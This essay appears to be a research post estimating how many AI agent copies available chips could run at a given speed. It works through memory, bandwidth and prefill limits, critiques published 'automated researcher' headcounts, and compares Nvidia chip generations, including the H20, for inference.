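| First | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 86% |
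| Second | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 97% |
| Third | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 56% |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 26% |

Bandwidth is sufficient if each model is spread over several chips. The first quarter's 75 copies per chip would run at about 105 tokens per second with one model on each chip, and at exactly 230 with one model for every four chips. In the first half of the year, the copies need more arithmetic throughput than real servers achieve, even before any prefill. By the fourth quarter there is plenty of throughput to spare, because algorithmic progress is forecast to shrink the model to a fifth of its size.

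The forecast's summary gives more optimistic figures than its table. A million copies at about 670 tokens per second would produce 2.6 times as much text as the 600,000 copies in the table's last row. If each copy's history takes up 25 GB, they would also need more than twice the bandwidth of the 10,000 chips. The summary describes the end of the year, while the table gives an average over the quarter, which may explain part of the difference. A smaller cache or speculative decoding could explain the rest.

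### With longer histories

A history of 20,000 tokens is short for an agent. At the AgentX median of 88,000 tokens, each history would take 110 GB, and 1,000 projected chips would hold 100,000 copies instead of 440,000. Those copies would still run at 45 tokens per second, because each pass reads the full memory either way. At the fast extreme, the 1,000 copies would slow only from 1,350 to about 1,180 tokens per second, because most of the data read in each pass is weights.

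In the scenario's first quarter, the 300,000 copies would run at about 76 tokens per second instead of 230. To keep them at 230, the company would have to cut the number of copies to about 68,000. Prefill reduces the number further. In the example step, an agent reads about four new tokens for each one it writes, so the model processes five tokens for every token of output. Including that work, and at 65% efficiency, arithmetic throughput would limit the company to about 31,000 copies, about a tenth of the published count.

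The next table starts from the forecast's 440,000 copies on 1,000 chips and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 instead of the 10-trillion-weight model | 22 million | All three nearly equal |
| 2 trillion weights, same cache | 600,000 | Memory |
| **No change** | **440,000** | **All three nearly equal** |
| 65% arithmetic efficiency | 290,000 | Arithmetic |
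| Mixture of experts, 20 trillion weights with 2.5 trillion active | 240,000 | Memory capacity |
| 30% bandwidth efficiency, ten chips per model | 170,000 | Bandwidth |
| 88,000 tokens of history | 100,000 | Memory |
| Four new input tokens per output token | 89,000 | Arithmetic |
| 230 tokens per second | 75,000 | Bandwidth |
| No grouped-query attention | 44,000 | Memory |
| 1,350 tokens per second | 1,000 | Bandwidth |

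Speed affects the count most, changing it by a factor of 440 between the forecast's two extremes, followed by the choice of model. Lengthening the history or including prefill each cuts the count by a factor of four or five. A more compact cache alone would not raise the count, because the chip's arithmetic capacity is already fully used.

The mixture-of-experts row uses the forecast's example of a model "equivalent" to one with 10 trillion ordinary weights. It needs a quarter of the arithmetic of that ordinary model but twice the memory for its weights. A single equivalent size can't give both the arithmetic and the memory, so a forecaster should state total and active weights separately.

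The number of copies also depends strongly on how fast each one runs. SemiAnalysis measured GB300 racks running GLM-5.3, a model with 744 billion weights. Each chip produced 15,727 tokens per second when each user got 152 tokens per second, and 3,637 when each user got 274. Dividing throughput per chip by speed per user gives about 103 copies per chip at the slower speed and 13 at the faster one, so making each copy 1.8 times faster cut the number of copies by a factor of almost eight.

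*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) has the best published comparison of how the choice of model affects the number of copies. Li and Bye estimated how many GB300-equivalents chipmakers could produce from 2025 to 2027 and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. They got about 1.9 billion simultaneous agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a figure Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an upper bound, and tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models. In working hours, their estimate for the most capable models equals 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which implies 33 to 167 million agents running day and night. The choice of model alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of roughly 11 to 57.

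Li and Bye's count for V4 Pro relies on serving benchmarks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives AA-AgentPerf results of 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. If Li and Bye used a number near 57.5, their hardware comes to about 33 million GB300s, and each would run only one to five agents on the most capable models. The calibrated estimate for Kimi K2.6 is 11 active copies per chip with histories of 128,000 tokens, so one to five seems plausible for models several times as large.

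### The projected chip and the racks of late 2026

No single chip today has 17.8 TB of memory, but whole racks come close to or exceed that. The Vera Rubin figures are one chip's specifications multiplied by 72, using NVIDIA's figure of 50 PFLOP/s per chip at 4 bits.

| | Projected 2027 chip | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 17.8 TB | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
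| Bandwidth | 720 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,584 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | About 400 PFLOP/s | 720 PFLOP/s | 1,080 PFLOP/s | 3,600 PFLOP/s |
| Operations per byte read | 560 | 1,250 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

Nvidia says Vera Rubin is already in full production. One rack has more than twice the bandwidth of the projected chip and nine times its 4-bit arithmetic speed. Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth, the opposite of the forecast. Prefill is therefore less of a problem on real racks than in the forecast's set-up, and bandwidth is a bigger problem.

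The advantage of a newer rack also depends on how fast the copies run. NVIDIA reports that the newer rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 rack when running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX sessions at 160 tokens per second per user. A GB300 rack probably has to run very small batches to reach that speed, so the gap should be much narrower for copies that run at 35 tokens per second.

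The forecast's estimate of total computing power has been accurate so far. AI 2027 expected the leading company to have 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year through 2025, according to Epoch AI. Another year at that rate would take it from 1.7 million H100-equivalents to 6.8 million by the end of 2026. Six per cent of that equals about 2,270 GB200 racks. Those racks have almost exactly the same 4-bit arithmetic speed as the forecast's 4,000 chips, but 45% of the bandwidth.

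Those racks could run about 2.6 million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, assuming histories of 88,000 tokens and Epoch AI's efficiencies. At the scenario's 230 tokens per second, they could run about 650,000 copies if speculative decoding tripled the tokens per pass. That is about twice the scenario's 300,000 copies for early 2027. With the forecast's 10-trillion-weight model, they could run fewer than 20,000 copies at that speed, even if links between racks caused no delay.

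## Why human-equivalent headcounts mislead

A headcount such as "a hundred million researchers" is easier to picture than "14 million sessions at 35 tokens per second", but converting copies into human workers requires extra assumptions about how fast people think, how long they work and how much text a job takes. In the best-known headcounts, most of these assumptions are in footnotes or missing.

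### Where the well-known numbers come from

Holden Karnofsky gave an early headcount on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumed 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run it:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

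Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. His calculation measures hardware only by its arithmetic and assumes that chips are as productive running the model as training it. AI 2027 assumes that training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic speed, but a GB200 rack with 1,000 long-running copies of Kimi K2.6 uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic speed for decode. With those figures, Karnofsky's count would fall to under 80 million.

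In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses prices to estimate that there could be about 100 million automated researchers by 2027. An hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, cost about $1, and OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so an hour of chip time bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, tens of millions of such chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens per hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, which makes this output equivalent to about 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

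A price reflects memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic, so it is a better basis than FLOP/s if the work resembles what customers were buying. But agents read far more than they write, and OpenAI also charged $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would have cost $1.03, compared with $0.03 for the output alone. Without prefix caching, the headcount would fall from 200 million to about 6 million.

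Aschenbrenner also seems to count speed twice. He uses a rule from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which an operator can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k at about 5, he converts 100 million researchers at 5 times human speed into 1 million at 100 times. But the 100 million are already human equivalents, so at 5 times human speed there would be only 20 million copies. The rule then gives 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed. Speeding up each copy can also reduce the number of copies by more than the rule predicts. In the GLM-5.3 measurements, making each copy 1.8 times as fast cut the number almost eightfold, compared with 2.4-fold under the rule.

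In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his definition of a powerful model from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: the resources used to train it could run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027, but doesn't specify a chip measure or history length. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. It is unclear whether the 50 million already accounts for this tenfold speed; if it doesn't, the country does as much thinking as 500 million people.

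| Headcount | Hardware measure | Human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: several hundred million for a year | Arithmetic | One person per 10^14 operations per second |
| Aschenbrenner: 100 million | Price of chip time and tokens | 100 tokens per minute |
| Amodei: millions, at 10–100 times human speed | None stated | None stated |
| AI 2027: 1 million, at 50 times human speed | Memory bandwidth | 10 words per second |

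The two explicit figures for human thinking speed differ by a factor of eight. Aschenbrenner calls his a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and suggests that readers consider their own internal monologue.

### One chip stock, two headcounts

Take Epoch AI's long-request figure for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, 500 million output tokens per second or 14 million copies. The usual way to turn this into workers is:

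workers = (tokens per second ÷ human tokens per second) × (hours a copy works ÷ hours a person works)

If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, each copy thinks 3.5 times as fast. It also works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, so the 14 million copies count as about 210 million human workers.

A forecaster could instead start from what engineers spend on tokens. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens per day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The chips produce 43 trillion tokens per day, enough for 1.7 million such engineers. The table shows these two results and three other possible allowances.

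| Tokens per worker per day | Basis | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 100 tokens per minute for eight hours | 1.3 billion |
| 288,000 | 10 tokens per second for eight hours | 210 million |
| 1 million | Average use per Meta employee | 43 million |
| 5 million | $300 of Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6 million |
| 25 million | $300 of Kimi K2.6 | 1.7 million |

(The first two rows assume that people work five days a week, which raises the count by 40%.)

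The 210 million figure would be right if a copy needed as many tokens to finish a job as a person has thoughts while doing it, but there is no reason to expect that. A copy may write out reasoning that an expert skips, and repeat work after a failed attempt. It may also recall in one line something a person would spend a morning looking up.

The 1.7 million figure misleads for a different reason, which is that it relies on a $300 spending limit for an engineer who still does the job. That limit is how much help one engineer is allowed to buy, not the price of enough tokens to replace the engineer. If Moonshot AI halved its price, $300 would buy 50 million tokens and the headcount would halve, even though the same chips would be doing the same work.

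The division also combines figures that assume different workloads. Epoch AI's figure of 25 million tokens assumes requests with 25,000 input tokens, 80% of them billed at the lower price for cached input. The figure of 500 million tokens per second assumes requests with 128,000 input tokens and no caching. With 25,000-token requests, the chips would produce 6 billion tokens per second, and the same division would give 21 million workers.

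A reader commenting on the blog Second Thoughts equated 16 million H100-equivalents with 160 million computer science graduates, and said this could be 100 times too high or 10 times too low. That is a casual guess about a different chip stock, but its range of 1.6 million to 1.6 billion graduates is about as wide as the table's.

### Tokens per task and success rate

Neither method accounts for how many tokens a copy uses per task, or how often it succeeds. Tokens per task have probably risen, though most of the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, enables new tasks largely by helping models use longer outputs well. Harder tasks also often need more steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared three kinds of coding work and found agentic coding uniquely expensive.

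Tokens per task can rise even when each token replaces as much human work as before. Models that move from ten-minute tasks to day-long ones use more tokens per task, but they also replace more hours of human work. To convert tokens into workers, a forecaster needs the number of tokens per hour of human work replaced, at the same quality.

The price indexes in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) do not show clearly whether token use per task has risen. Zhu combined posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price per token, at constant capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. A slower fall in the price per completed task would suggest rising token use. Of Zhu's three versions of a per-task index, two rose and one fell, and the uncertainty range of each included zero change.

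The index could not have detected a rise in models' token use over time, because Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to every earlier month. The November version of the paper withdraws the first version's per-task result. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold per year since 2023. For a fixed task, the same money therefore buys far more completed work each year, even if frontier tasks use more tokens.

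Token use also varies too much for a single average to be reliable. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, eight models were each run four times on 500 problems, and the most expensive problems also varied most in cost between runs. *GABench* (2026), a test of agents on graph analysis, reports averages of about 100,000 input tokens for graph theory and 193,000 for machine learning on graphs. Models that used more tokens did not consistently succeed more often. Gemini 3 Flash was often among the heaviest users but had moderate or low success rates, so a headcount based on tokens would often rank it among the models doing the most work.

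Failures increase the resources needed for each completed task. If half of all attempts succeed and a test can identify the good ones, each success uses, on average, twice the tokens of one attempt. If no test can identify them, someone has to check every result. The success rate also depends on the standard the work must meet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. A million copies of any of those models would not equal a million Epoch AI employees, although they might do a great deal of useful work.

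### What another identical copy adds

A thousand people bring a thousand educations to a problem. A thousand copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters when a group pools its judgements:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judgements and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. As n grows, the effective number levels off at 1 ÷ ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand samples are worth only about ten independent ones.

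Measured correlations are often much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1–0.3. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software.

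| Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Most that any size of group could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 | 3.3–10 |
| Three AI models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Five AI models, classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. Averaging removes the random error, which varies between samples from one model, but it leaves a bias on each question that 15 different models largely shared, with correlations of 0.60–0.83 depending on the method. Copies of a single model presumably share even more of their errors. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

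A majority vote among models can even score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

However, the formula applies only to judgements about the same question. A thousand copies that each fix a different bug do a thousand times the work of one. In research, copies can also try many ideas and keep whichever scores best in an experiment, so only one idea has to be good. The benefit of more copies is then limited by how different their ideas are.

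*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes ten runs in which teams of AI agents looked for training methods to fix problems such as deception. Most teams settled on one type of method partway through, and their work after that added only the last fifth of the final score. Three teams kept exploring to the end. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. In VirSci, one of the systems it covers, the best team had eight members.

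Chance makes identical copies diverge. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often levelled off at quite different scores, each stuck in what the paper calls an "idea basin". Its method splits an agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy keeps the files but starts with an empty history, and the agent then continues from the best copy. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this scored 44% higher than running separate agents and picking the best, although both approaches used the same computing power and would have the same headcount.

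Copies also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines four agents that were rewriting a software library in assembly language and could read each other's notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them each built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. One agent had written its plan in the notes, but the other would have had to reread the right note to see it.

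Stricter coordination can also slow agents down. Cursor, which makes coding software, had agents lock a shared file while claiming tasks in it. The agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Human teams also duplicate work and wait for each other, so a real workforce would have some of this loss too. But a company can hire people in stages and give them managers, while in forecasts of automated research, hundreds of thousands of copies start at once.

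### Competition with experiments

AI researcher copies need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or about ten per employee if it had 1,000 employees. For early 2027 it projects 980,000 H100-equivalents for experiments and 300,000 copies running at about 20 times human speed. That is about three experiment chips per copy but only 0.16 per human-equivalent researcher, about one-sixtieth of the 2024 ratio. These figures are forecasts and guesses.

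With so few chips to experiment on, the extra researchers could spend most of their effort choosing and checking experiments. Aschenbrenner accepts that computing power for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck, and that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster. But he argues that automated researchers could use the chips at least ten times as effectively by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments are worth running. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments alone could save 3 to 10 times the computing power on most projects.

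He thinks perhaps the best counterargument comes from his friend James Bradbury. Academic machine learning already has at least tens of thousands of researchers. If more research effort speeds up progress that much, they should be contributing more to the leading labs' progress than they do. Academics have much less computing power than the labs do, which fits the view that researchers contribute little without experiments.

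### Headcounts as rough bounds

People who publish headcounts mostly use them to argue that there would be an enormous number of automated researchers. Aschenbrenner writes that the exact numbers matter little beyond showing that the idea is plausible. The argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* requires only that labs could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

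That claim holds even under the conversion in the table that gives the fewest workers. The 660,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 that 6% of OpenAI's chips could run would generate 23 million tokens per second. At 25 million tokens per worker per day, this is about 80,000 workers, still more than a hundred times the few hundred researchers and engineers that Aschenbrenner attributes to a leading lab. If a model could do the whole job with that many tokens, labs would have far more researchers than they do now.

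A headcount is much less useful for estimating how much research would speed up, because the speedup depends on how different the copies' ideas are and how many experiments they can run. It is also a poor way to compare two countries' chips. If one country has twice the other's bandwidth, a 120-fold uncertainty about tokens per worker hides the difference. Comparing tokens directly would remove that uncertainty.

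### Tasks per day and other units

A better unit is the number of tasks of a given kind that a chip stock can complete per day, at a stated quality:

tasks per day = output tokens per second × 86,400 × success rate ÷ tokens per attempt

Suppose the task is to make a program run twice as fast without breaking its tests. If an attempt takes 2 million output tokens and half of attempts succeed, the 500 million tokens per second would be enough to complete about 11 million such tasks per day. If a harder version takes 8 million tokens and a quarter of attempts succeed, the figure falls to 1.35 million. The calculation doesn't require assumptions about human thinking speed or the length of a working week, and anyone can check its two new inputs, tokens per attempt and success rate, by running the model.

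The throughput figure must be measured on requests like those in the task, with the same history length and cache hit rate. A forecaster should also state how long one task takes and how many chips remain for experiments.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a way to compare agents with people by how much each would have to spend to reach the same score on a task. It represents each agent and each person by a curve that relates spending to score. For example, doubling a program's speed might cost $50 with an agent and $2,000 with an engineer, while quadrupling it might cost $10,000 with the agent and $6,000 with the engineer. Per dollar, the agent would then be worth 40 engineers for the doubling and 0.6 for the quadrupling.

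Even this comparison will stop working for some tasks. METR notes that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful as models get very good. Once no person can match the agent's score at any price, the agent has no human equivalent on that task. A forecaster can still count how many such tasks the chips complete in a day.

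## Older and export-compliant chips as hosts for AI researchers

Companies keep AI chips in service for years, so a real stock usually mixes several generations. The table compares six Nvidia chips released between 2020 and 2025. The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export limits.

| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | 4-bit TFLOP/s | Memory | Bandwidth | Link speed, each way | 8-bit operations per byte read |
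|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 (integers only) | None | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 300 GB/s | 310 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 590 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | None | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 74 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 410 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 560 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 560 |

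The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, and the Blackwell figures from SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists arithmetic speeds twice as high because NVIDIA assumes the chip can skip zeros.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but 20% more memory and 19% more bandwidth. Its share of the world's chips therefore depends heavily on the metric. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report, estimates how many chips of each kind were in place by the end of 2025. Combining its counts with the specifications gives these shares:

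| Chips | Number | Share of 8-bit speed | Share of memory | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 million | 33% | 28% | 28% |
| H20 | 1.46 million | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Blackwell | 3.1 million | 65% | 58% | 58% |

(The memory and bandwidth columns treat the first group as H100s and the Blackwells as GB200s. Many were H200s and B300s, so the H20's true share of memory is somewhat lower.)

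### Prefill and decode on an H20

Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips* argues from theoretical calculations that the H20 runs large models well despite its slow arithmetic. The argument is sound for decode with grouped-query attention. When eight heads share each key-value pair, attention at 8-bit precision needs about 16 operations per byte read from memory, well below the 74 an H20 can perform. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode speed, and the H20 should decode about 19% faster than an H100.

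Kimi K2.6 is an exception because its latent attention takes about 240 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed limits an H20 even during decode. The table gives the H20's speed at each kind of work as a multiple of the H100's. The last column applies Epoch AI's measured efficiencies.

| Work | At specified speeds | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Decode, reading weights for a small batch | 1.19 | 1.19 |
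| Decode, grouped-query attention | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Decode, latent attention | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Prefill is the H20's main weakness. If a server loses an agent's 88,000-token history, eight H20s need about 10 seconds to recompute it, compared with 1.5 seconds for eight H100s. H20 owners therefore have more to gain from storing histories between turns.

The next table shows the estimated number of copies of Kimi K2.6 that an eight-chip server can run, with histories of 88,000 tokens and no speculative decoding. The estimates assume about four new input tokens per output token, as in the specimen step.

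| Server | Histories that fit | Copies writing at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 45 | 8 |
| H100 | 45 | 15 |
| H20 | 87 | 18 |
| H200 | 200 | 23 |
| B200 | 300 | 45 |
| B300 | 530 | 45 |

Bandwidth sets the number of copies in every row. On the H20, the arithmetic limit is only slightly higher, at 22 copies. Some agents read 26 uncached tokens for each one they write, as in a request with 142,016 input tokens, 92% of them cached, and 444 output tokens. At that ratio, arithmetic would limit the H20 server to about five copies, while the H100 server would still run 15.

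Speculative decoding also helps the H100 more, because checking guesses takes spare arithmetic capacity, which the H20 lacks. On the H100 it could raise the count to 45 copies, at which point memory is full. But if the weights take 590 GB instead of 500 GB, an H100 server has room for only 16 histories and an H20 server for 57, which puts the two chips roughly level.

A vendor's test, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)*, suggests what happens when a model's weights nearly fill the memory. It ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on eight H20s with 2,048 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens per request. The typical wait for the first token seems to have been about 1.3 seconds with 16 simultaneous requests and about 24 seconds with 32. At 8 bits each, the model's 671 billion weights take up most of the server's memory, so later requests were probably waiting for space.

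### Pairing old chips with new ones

An operator with both kinds of chip can run prefill on the newer chips and decode on the H20s, as Zhao and Liu recommend. Few chips suit this split better than the H20, because most of the others in the table resemble one another in their ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth.

In the running example, a server with eight B200s could do the prefill for about 580 copies, enough to serve 32 H20 servers. An operator without Blackwell chips could use H200 servers, which would each handle about 250 copies. An H20 server that no longer does prefill has enough arithmetic capacity to decode for 54 copies, compared with 22 when it does both, so speculative decoding becomes worthwhile. At an average of two tokens per pass, it would raise the number of copies per H20 server from 18 to about 27.

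The links between the two groups carry keys and values. In the example step, the 875 new tokens produce only 31 MB of cache, which a 400-gigabit network card can send in under a millisecond. But the prefill chips have to compare those new tokens with the whole history. If the history is stored only on the H20s, the H20s have to send 3.1 GB to the prefill chips at every turn.

If 580 copies each take a turn about every six seconds, sending only the new cache entries requires 3 GB/s, and sending the full histories requires 290 GB/s. Eight network cards can carry 400 GB/s, which is enough to send even the full histories for Kimi K2.6. It would not be enough with an ordinary grouped-query cache of 125 KB per token, which would require over 1,000 GB/s. Keeping a duplicate of each history in the prefill servers' DRAM avoids most of this traffic.

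The software has to put each piece of cache in the right place, which is harder when the two groups divide the model differently. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in the serving program SGLang, where it sent only the uncached part of a history but sometimes stored it at the wrong position. A benchmark that measured only speed would not have revealed the fault, but in a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found 2 of 128 planted facts before the repair and all 128 afterwards.

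In models with linear-attention layers, such as Kimi K3, the prefill chips must also send the decode chips the fixed-size state of each linear layer. Otherwise, the decode chips start from a blank state. Developers were still adding support for this transfer to vLLM in August.

### What tests of Hopper chips show

The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, so comparing the two helps show how much memory matters. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although its bandwidth is 1.4 times as high. The H200 processed 32 requests at once, and the H100 processed 8. At 8 bits, the model's weights leave about 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200.

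In December 2025, before the agent benchmarks appeared, IFP argued that Hopper chips were nearly as cost-effective as Blackwells for many uses. Nvidia had advertised the GB200 as 30 times better than the H200. IFP divided that by three factors:

- **Number format: 2.** Nvidia had compared 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H200.
- **Links: 3.5.** The GB200s were in a 72-chip rack, while the H200s had fast links only within groups of eight.
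- **Price: 2.5.** An H200 costs much less.

The remaining advantage is about 1.7 times per dollar. The second factor is doubtful because it assumes that an operator can join H200s into much larger groups. Nvidia once advertised such a 256-chip system but no longer appears to sell it. Industry experts told IFP to expect a Blackwell advantage of 2.5 to 5 times over H200s in ordinary servers when running a large mixture-of-experts model.

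Later measurements are mostly worse for Hopper:

| Comparison | Model | Advantage of the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 over H100, per dollar | gpt-oss-120b | 4.5 |
| B300 over H100, per dollar | Qwen3.5 397B | 12 |
| GB300 rack over H200, per dollar | AgentX workload | Up to 10 |
| GB300 rack over H200, per megawatt | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 15 |
| GB300 rack over H200, per megawatt | Kimi K3 | Up to 80 |

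The Qwen3.5 figure comes from Quilici and colleagues. The other figures come from NVIDIA, which has an interest in selling the newer chips. NVIDIA's gpt-oss-120b comparison also used different serving software on each chip. "Up to" figures give the gap at the output speed where it is widest, and the gap may be smaller for copies running at 35 tokens per second.

IFP probably underestimated the gap because it left memory capacity out of its comparison, reasoning that memory was unlikely to limit the H200 because it has more memory per unit of arithmetic than a Blackwell chip. But the model's weights leave much less room for agents' histories on a server with less memory, which is why the H200 kept up with the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 only when it served few agents.

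Hopper chips' lack of 4-bit arithmetic probably matters less. They still save memory and bandwidth by storing weights at 4 bits, and with long histories most of the arithmetic is attention, which newer chips also run at 8 bits.

Hopper also gets less attention from software developers. Quilici and colleagues found that it ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because of the model's size and partly because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had made Hopper a priority. They write that Hopper needs its own tuned routines for K3, including ones for splitting the model over 32 chips. An owner with thousands of Hopper chips and good engineers could write these routines, so the factor of 80 may shrink.

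For small models, older chips deliver about as much throughput per dollar as newer ones. GMI Cloud's 2026 price list includes rough speeds for a model with 70 billion weights. Dividing these by its rental prices gives 60–80 tokens per second for each dollar per hour on the H100, 58–77 on the H200 and 63–80 on the B200 (whose speed is an estimate). Amazon's guidance, which Nexithon Technologies reproduces, ranks the cheaper L40S above the H100 and H200 on throughput per dollar. The L40S's 48 GB of memory is enough for many mid-size models but of little use for one with a trillion weights.

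### When an owner retires an old chip

Chips that fall behind for training the largest models can still run smaller ones. IFP found that recent generations were used to train frontier models for about four years. At that rate, the H100 would leave frontier training around 2026. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mostly of Hopper chips. Nvidia now releases a new generation nearly every year, so later chips may leave frontier training sooner.

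Rental prices suggest a much longer working life. AlphaOneIndex's *AI inference benchmarks* lists A100s at $1.50–3.00 an hour in 2026, six years after their release, and GMI Cloud charges $2.00 an hour for an H100. IFP's 2025 price survey includes the V100, released in 2017. The next table combines IFP's median prices and maximum power for eight-chip servers with the Kimi K2.6 estimates.

| Server | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Rent per kWh | Copies per dollar per hour | Copies per kW |
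|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $3.76 | 3.5 kW | $1.07 | – | – |
| A100 | $11.00 | 6.5 kW | $1.69 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| H200 | $22.58 | 10.2 kW | $2.21 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| B200 | $35.40 | 14.3 kW | $2.48 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| B300 | $41.24 | 15.1 kW | $2.73 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

At 10 cents per kWh, an A100 server uses at most 65 cents of electricity per hour and earns $11. An owner with power to spare therefore has no reason to switch it off, however inefficient it is. The number of chips then limits how many AI researcher copies can run, and each old chip adds to the total.

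When a data centre has no spare power, each old server takes power that a new one could use. Artificial Analysis therefore uses agents per megawatt as its main measure. In its first round of results, as reported by Wccftech, a megawatt supported 61,400 agents on GB300 racks and 2,600 on H200s. A company with 10 MW of H200s could go from 26,000 agents to about 600,000 by switching to GB300 racks, if it could buy them and wanted to run a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

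The difference is far smaller in the rental market. Replacing H200 servers with B300 servers raises the rent per kWh by only 24%, before subtracting the cost of the new chips. Many customers presumably rent old chips for small models and other work that doesn't need a rack, so a cloud company may keep H200s that a lab running large agents would replace.

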